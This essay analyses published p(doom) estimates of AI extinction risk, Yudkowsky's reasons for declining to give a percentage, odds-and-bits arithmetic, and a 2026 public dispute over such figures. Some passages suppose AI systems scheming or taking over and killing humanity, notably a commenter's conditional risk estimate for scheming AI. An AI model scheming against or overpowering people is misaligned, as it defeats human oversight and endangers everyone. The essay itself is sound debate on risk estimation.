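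The same person can have several figures. The book's website quotes Paul Christiano as giving a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% probability that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. Alexander's list has Christiano at 10–20%, and other tables have him at 50%. Hinton has given a figure above 50% for his own judgment and one of 10–20% after allowing for people who disagree with him. Yudkowsky isn't known for deferring to average opinion, but nobody seems to have asked him which kind of figure he would be giving.

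Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, is meant to fix this by sorting people according to their reasoning about whether outside controls on AI are sufficient. That is an improvement, but its most pessimistic group is "Near-certain — alignment unsolvable". The second half of that label doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who thinks people could solve alignment with enough time and retries.

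### What the differences amount to

These sources all present Yudkowsky as very pessimistic, but their figures, which range from 90% to 99.999%, differ much more as odds than the gap of about ten percentage points suggests. The next table gives the odds of catastrophe against survival, so more bits mean that catastrophe is more likely, whereas in the 2022 post they meant that survival was more likely.

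The last column shows how much room each figure leaves for error. Suppose that survival is impossible if Yudkowsky's argument is right. Let *w* be the probability that the argument is wrong, and *s* the chance of survival if it is. Then

$$P(\text{survival}) = w \times s$$

The table takes *s* to be 50%.

| Catastrophe | Odds | Bits | Chance of survival | Chance that the argument is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
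| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.2 | 1 in 10 | 20% |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 4.2 | 1 in 20 | 10% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 | 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 99.5% | 199 to 1 | 7.6 | 1 in 200 | 1% |
| 99.999% | about 100,000 to 1 | 16.6 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.002% |

Going from 90% to 99.5% adds 9.5 percentage points and multiplies the odds by about 22. Going from 99.5% to 99.999% adds only half a percentage point but multiplies the odds by about 500. In terms of odds, Hinton's figure is therefore much further from Roose's than Roose's is from Alexander's.

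Higher probabilities also require more evidence. A person who starts at even odds would reach 91% after one observation that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Reaching 99.999% would take five such observations, each independent of the others. Independent evidence that strong is hard to find for a technology nobody has built, and people who share a theory about AI tend to count the same evidence several times.

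Yudkowsky would probably reject the 50% in the last column, since his rocket comparison implies that a mistake in his argument is unlikely to help humanity much. If humanity had only a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe even when his argument is wrong, he could allow a 10% probability of being wrong and still put the probability of catastrophe at 99.5%. To put it at 99.999%, he could allow only a 0.02% probability of being wrong, or one in 5,000. The book's website understandably calls 99.999% insane, since few people can be that sure of any long argument, especially one about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

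If the high figures are meant as all-things-considered probabilities, they must also account for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky told Roose, in the text that DT Next reprinted, that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down. If he gives such a treaty even a 2% chance of happening and lasting, and it would prevent the catastrophe, his overall probability can't exceed 98%, however sure he is about the technology. A person can campaign for something they give a 0.5% chance, and the 2022 post more or less recommends doing so, but 99% and above makes more sense as a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence.

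Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has given an estimate closer to an all-things-considered one. According to AI Impacts, in 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI by 2070 at 77%, or odds of a little over 3 to 1 (1.7 bits). He used Joe Carlsmith's six-step model, whose first two steps are the probabilities that people will be able to build such systems and that they will have strong reasons to. The AI Impacts wiki lists Soares among the people who called their estimates rough or provisional, and he may have changed his mind since. The 77% doesn't contradict the title of the book he and Yudkowsky published in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the estimate has a deadline and includes the chance that nobody builds such systems.

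## Why he declines to give a percentage

Yudkowsky was reluctant to put percentages on his beliefs long before people began asking for his p(doom). In his July 2008 essay *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he advised readers that "Numbers should come from numbers", meaning that a probability is worth stating if a numerical method produced it, such as counting how often something has happened. He thought people usually shouldn't turn a mere feeling into a percentage and then reason as though they had calculated it.

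Yudkowsky still accepted probability theory. He compared it to fundamental physics, which always applies but often takes too much computation to use directly. A baseball player does better to run and catch the ball than to work out a probability for each spot where it might land. Yudkowsky thought the brain's wordless sense of uncertainty often works this way, and that putting it into words can make it worse. So he mostly writes "maybe" and "probably" rather than figures like 40% or 95%.

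### The collider and the lottery

His main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that physicists were about to switch on. At a conference on global catastrophes, a speaker had estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers showing the collider was safe contained an error and, if they did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine would destroy the world. Together these give a risk of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted the worry, but he thought the invented numbers made a shaky argument look authoritative. They also made it seem that another physics paper might settle the matter, although anyone could raise the same doubt about the new paper.

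He then admitted to an inconsistency. A lottery with a one in a million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the Large Hadron Collider did. Yet he didn't believe he could make a million statements as certain as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong about only one of them.

One commenter showed that these views lead to inconsistent preferences. Imagine a machine that picks one of a million such statements at random and destroys the world if it is false. Yudkowsky expects more than one of the statements to be false, so he should prefer the lottery to the machine. Suppose someone draws a number from one to a million before running the lottery. If the number is 500,000, they skip the lottery and destroy the world only if the collider would have done so. Yudkowsky should welcome this change, because the collider worries him less than the lottery.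 He should also welcome the same change for every other number, using a different statement each time. But together these changes turn the lottery into the machine he rejected, and someone could have charged him a small fee for each one.

The commenter could find this circle only because Yudkowsky had attached numbers to his intuitions. Yudkowsky had said in the essay that numbers can expose contradictions without showing which belief to fix, and he preferred to leave this one unresolved until he could see how to become more accurate. That is reasonable, but a person who never states numbers may not find out that their beliefs conflict.

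The essay contains one invented figure, Yudkowsky's 75% probability that the conference speakers would have used the same numbers whatever physicists had published. It was presumably a joke, but another commenter found it useful because they had assumed he felt more strongly.

### Five objections to p(doom)

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a thread on X, which a LessWrong user reposted on 22 August 2025 as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading at parties their made-up dates for when AI would arrive, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they started trading p(doom) instead. He gave five reasons for disliking it.

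Yudkowsky wants the figure to depend on what people do. One LessWrong commenter put the chance that anybody will be alive in a hundred years at 7%, or 98% if all AI research somehow stopped. The two numbers together are much more informative than the 7% alone, because they show that the commenter thinks the danger is avoidable. But this is a reason to give more figures, so it can't justify giving none. Conditional figures can also mislead. A commenter on the repost objected that a figure for superintelligence built "with present techniques" may exaggerate the risk, since its builders will use whatever techniques exist by then, and that listeners will keep confusing the two cases.

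He also says that people with the same number may have very different models of what will happen. Another commenter compared p(doom) to the average of a list of numbers. Two people at a party tell each other their averages, both say seven, and they conclude that they agree, even if their lists have no number in common. Before they spoke, they at least knew that they didn't know what was on each other's lists. But this problem comes from stopping after giving the number, and the two could go on to compare their lists.

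Yudkowsky's more personal reason is that he senses the danger as rough log odds, and that forcing this sense into explicit figures "may do violence to your own mind". He made the same argument in the 2008 essay. It is the only one of his five reasons that would also rule out ranges and conditional figures, and it is the hardest to check. One commenter, who had seen him make the claim many times without defending it at length, thought that the added clarity and the chance to test one number against another outweighed any such harm.

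The comparison with catching a ball does little to justify withholding a number. A baseball player has tried to catch thousands of balls and found out within seconds whether each attempt worked. Nobody has had such practice with superintelligence, so there is little reason to trust an unspoken feeling about it more than a stated number. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the number would come from the same feeling and be no more accurate, but it would still be easier to check for contradictions.

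His next complaint is that most people can't give a meaningful percentage because they have never had basic training in calibration. That seems right, and it suggests using ranges. The user who reposted the thread recommends saying "somewhere between X and Y%" over words like "unlikely", which people interpret differently. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, as accepting "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent". Even this very wide range shows that Leike disagreed with Yudkowsky. Lack of training is a poor excuse for Yudkowsky himself, who has been writing about calibration for most of his career.

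Finally, he thinks people use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a LessWrong post that is more favourable to the question than he is, gives him some support. It says that an employee of a leading AI company who answers with less than 1% probably doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways", which is close to the habit he describes because it judges the person by the number. But giving up percentages wouldn't end the habit, since people can sort each other just as quickly by whether they think everyone will die.

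### The question he prefers

Yudkowsky suggests that people who want to learn how others think should ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" In his TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he in effect answers this question by calling for the worldwide ban, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and for a record of every sale of GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI.

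One commenter answered that if AGI needs far more computing power than the largest current systems, the minimum policy is a permanent halt enforced by a treaty between China and the United States. If somebody could build it for under $50 million with a few simple ideas, perhaps no policy would be enough. Unlike "90%", this answer shows what the commenter is unsure about and which discovery would change the plan.

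Other commenters found the question confusing. They asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, and why there should be a single necessary and sufficient policy when several partial ones might work together. One objected that every policy leaves some chance of extinction, and couldn't tell whether he wanted that chance to be 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Someone replied that if you ask how to fix a door and hear that it needs a new hinge, you don't complain that the hinge has only a certain probability of working. The response was that fixing doors is far easier than predicting the future, and that nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years.

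The best alternative offered in the thread was to ask what policy would make you stop regarding extinction from AI as civilisation's top priority. This question is clearer and can replace p(doom) in conversation, but answering it still requires a rough idea of how likely extinction would be under that policy and how much risk is tolerable.

### "Can't" and "won't"

A note on the book's website adds that giving a single probability is defeatist because it lumps together people who think the world can't prevent a catastrophe and people who think it can but won't. If most pessimists are in the second group but everybody assumes they are in the first, their pessimism could bring about a preventable disaster.

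Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose two people both put the risk at 90%. One thinks it is 90% whatever governments do. The other thinks it is 95% without a treaty and 5% with one, and gives the treaty about a 6% chance:

$$0.94 \times 95\% + 0.06 \times 5\% \approx 90\%$$

Two people can both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 90% and disagree about whether a treaty to halt AI development would help. One thinks the treaty wouldn't change the risk, so he has no reason to campaign for it. The other thinks that raising the treaty's chance by ten percentage points would cut the risk by nine points. A listener who hears only "90%" can't tell whether campaigning is pointless or urgent, and if enough listeners decide it is pointless, there will be no treaty.

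The note also says that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI immediately. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance means 400 million expected deaths. On this view, whether the true figure is 5% or 99% hardly matters for policy.

This is consistent with the risk of nearly 50% that Yudkowsky would accept in "AGI Ruin" only because the alternatives differ. A 50% risk is a great improvement on near-certain death, but even 5% is intolerable if humanity could simply stop developing AI. Someone who expected AI to save hundreds of millions of lives, or who thought a ban would fail, might not agree that a 5% risk is enough reason to stop.

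The note appears, a little awkwardly, under a list of scientists and their p(doom) figures. According to the note, readers should take the numbers as a sign that experts see an emergency, not as accurate estimates. This is sensible, and it is a concession that rough figures can be worth publishing.

### What he says when someone asks

The day after the TIME essay appeared in March 2023, Yudkowsky recorded an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked what share of the worlds in which humanity survives, even if the chance of survival is only 1%, involve making people smarter. Yudkowsky did not say whether he agreed with the 1%. He said that we were "mainly in the territory of Hail Mary passes" (desperate last attempts) and listed some, such as using brain scans to train people out of rationalising.

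Patel later asked whether training AI on human writing at least made a good outcome more likely than growing it with no human influence. Yudkowsky answered, "Maybe you're an order of magnitude likelier. 0% instead of 0%." As in the 2022 post, he was willing to estimate the improvement (a factor of ten, or about 3.3 bits) but not the starting probability. This is somewhat reasonable. A reader of the 2008 essay had observed that people can often judge how strongly evidence favours a claim even when they have no basis for giving the claim a probability.

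The one probability he gave in the interview was about GPT-5, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. He agreed there was a more than 50% chance that it wouldn't end the world. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and didn't end the world, but nobody can say how good the forecast was, because "more than 50%" could mean 51% or 99.9%.

He had been more precise about AI's progress in mathematics. In late 2021, he and Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it below 8%. Christiano published both forecasts in February 2022. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

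Taking the forecasts as exactly 16% and 8%, Yudkowsky had given the actual result twice the probability, so he comes out one bit ahead. If no AI had managed it, Christiano would have gained

$$\log_2 \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and one result can't show that anyone is well calibrated. But Yudkowsky's 16% was also a judgment, with no numerical method behind it. He seems willing to break his own rule when a question has a deadline and a clear result. Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* makes the usual case for giving numbers, that over time people can see who has predicted well. A correct forecast of extinction couldn't be scored this way, because nobody would be alive to do it.

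That is a good reason not to treat p(doom) as a test of forecasting skill, but people also use probabilities to tell others what they think. One commenter on the X thread thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of an AI takeover without ever giving an overall estimate, and found the refusal especially odd from someone as opinionated as Yudkowsky. The commenter mostly values conditional figures, such as the risk if AI systems are scheming and a leading company has a certain plan for dealing with the scheming.

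*In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a more modest case for giving a number. It concedes that the number is of little use between two people who already know the arguments, but most people don't know them, and asking what someone believes leads naturally to asking why. The author puts the probability at about 80%, while admitting to being poorly calibrated on such things. The remaining 20% comes mostly from the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely. That explanation is more useful than the figure, though a reader might never have asked for it without the figure.

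Although Yudkowsky declines to give a percentage, people still attribute figures to him. TIME's short profile *Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives his estimate as 99%, and Kevin Roose remembers hearing 99.5% from him. If he published a range with its conditions, journalists would at least have an accurate range to quote.

### The dispute in 2026

The subject reached a much wider public in the second week of September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. The post was more specific than most in naming both an event and a deadline. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted it correctly but a few lines later misstated the deadline as 2030.

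Shendruk mainly complained that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", with no data behind it, and that combining many experts' hunches only produces another hunch. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public will take a figure of 10% from an alignment lead as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be as bad as extinction and thought "AI" named the hazard too vaguely.

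Much of this repeats what Yudkowsky wrote about the collider in 2008, but the critics use it for a different purpose. Shendruk thinks talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as fraud with faked videos, while Yudkowsky thinks exchanging probability estimates distracts them from working out how to survive. The lack of data doesn't show which of them is right, because it undermines a confident estimate of 0.1% as much as a confident estimate of 10%.

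Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock improved forecasting by making people define the event, set a deadline and wait to see what happened, which doesn't work well for human extinction. Tetlock is now involved in a project where AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths, that people could observe and learn from. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Yudkowsky probably wouldn't find this reassuring, because he expects superintelligence to kill everyone before weaker systems have killed a million.

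Harford also doubted that an accurate number would be enough. He retold the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but forgot to ask whether customers would want it in mainframes or laptops. The story illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint that a figure can hide the model behind it.

Some decisions do need a figure, however. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained why he had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety, even though he didn't know how worried to be. He wrote that if they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Like Yudkowsky's log odds, this calculation uses only a change in probability, but the change has to be in percentage points. Gaining 0.1 points takes more than 170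 times as many bits if humanity's chance of survival is 0.1% as it does if the chance is 50%. A mathematician choosing between AI safety and climate change, which Gowers had until recently worried about more, would need at least a rough idea of whether the chance of survival is closer to 0.1% or 50%.
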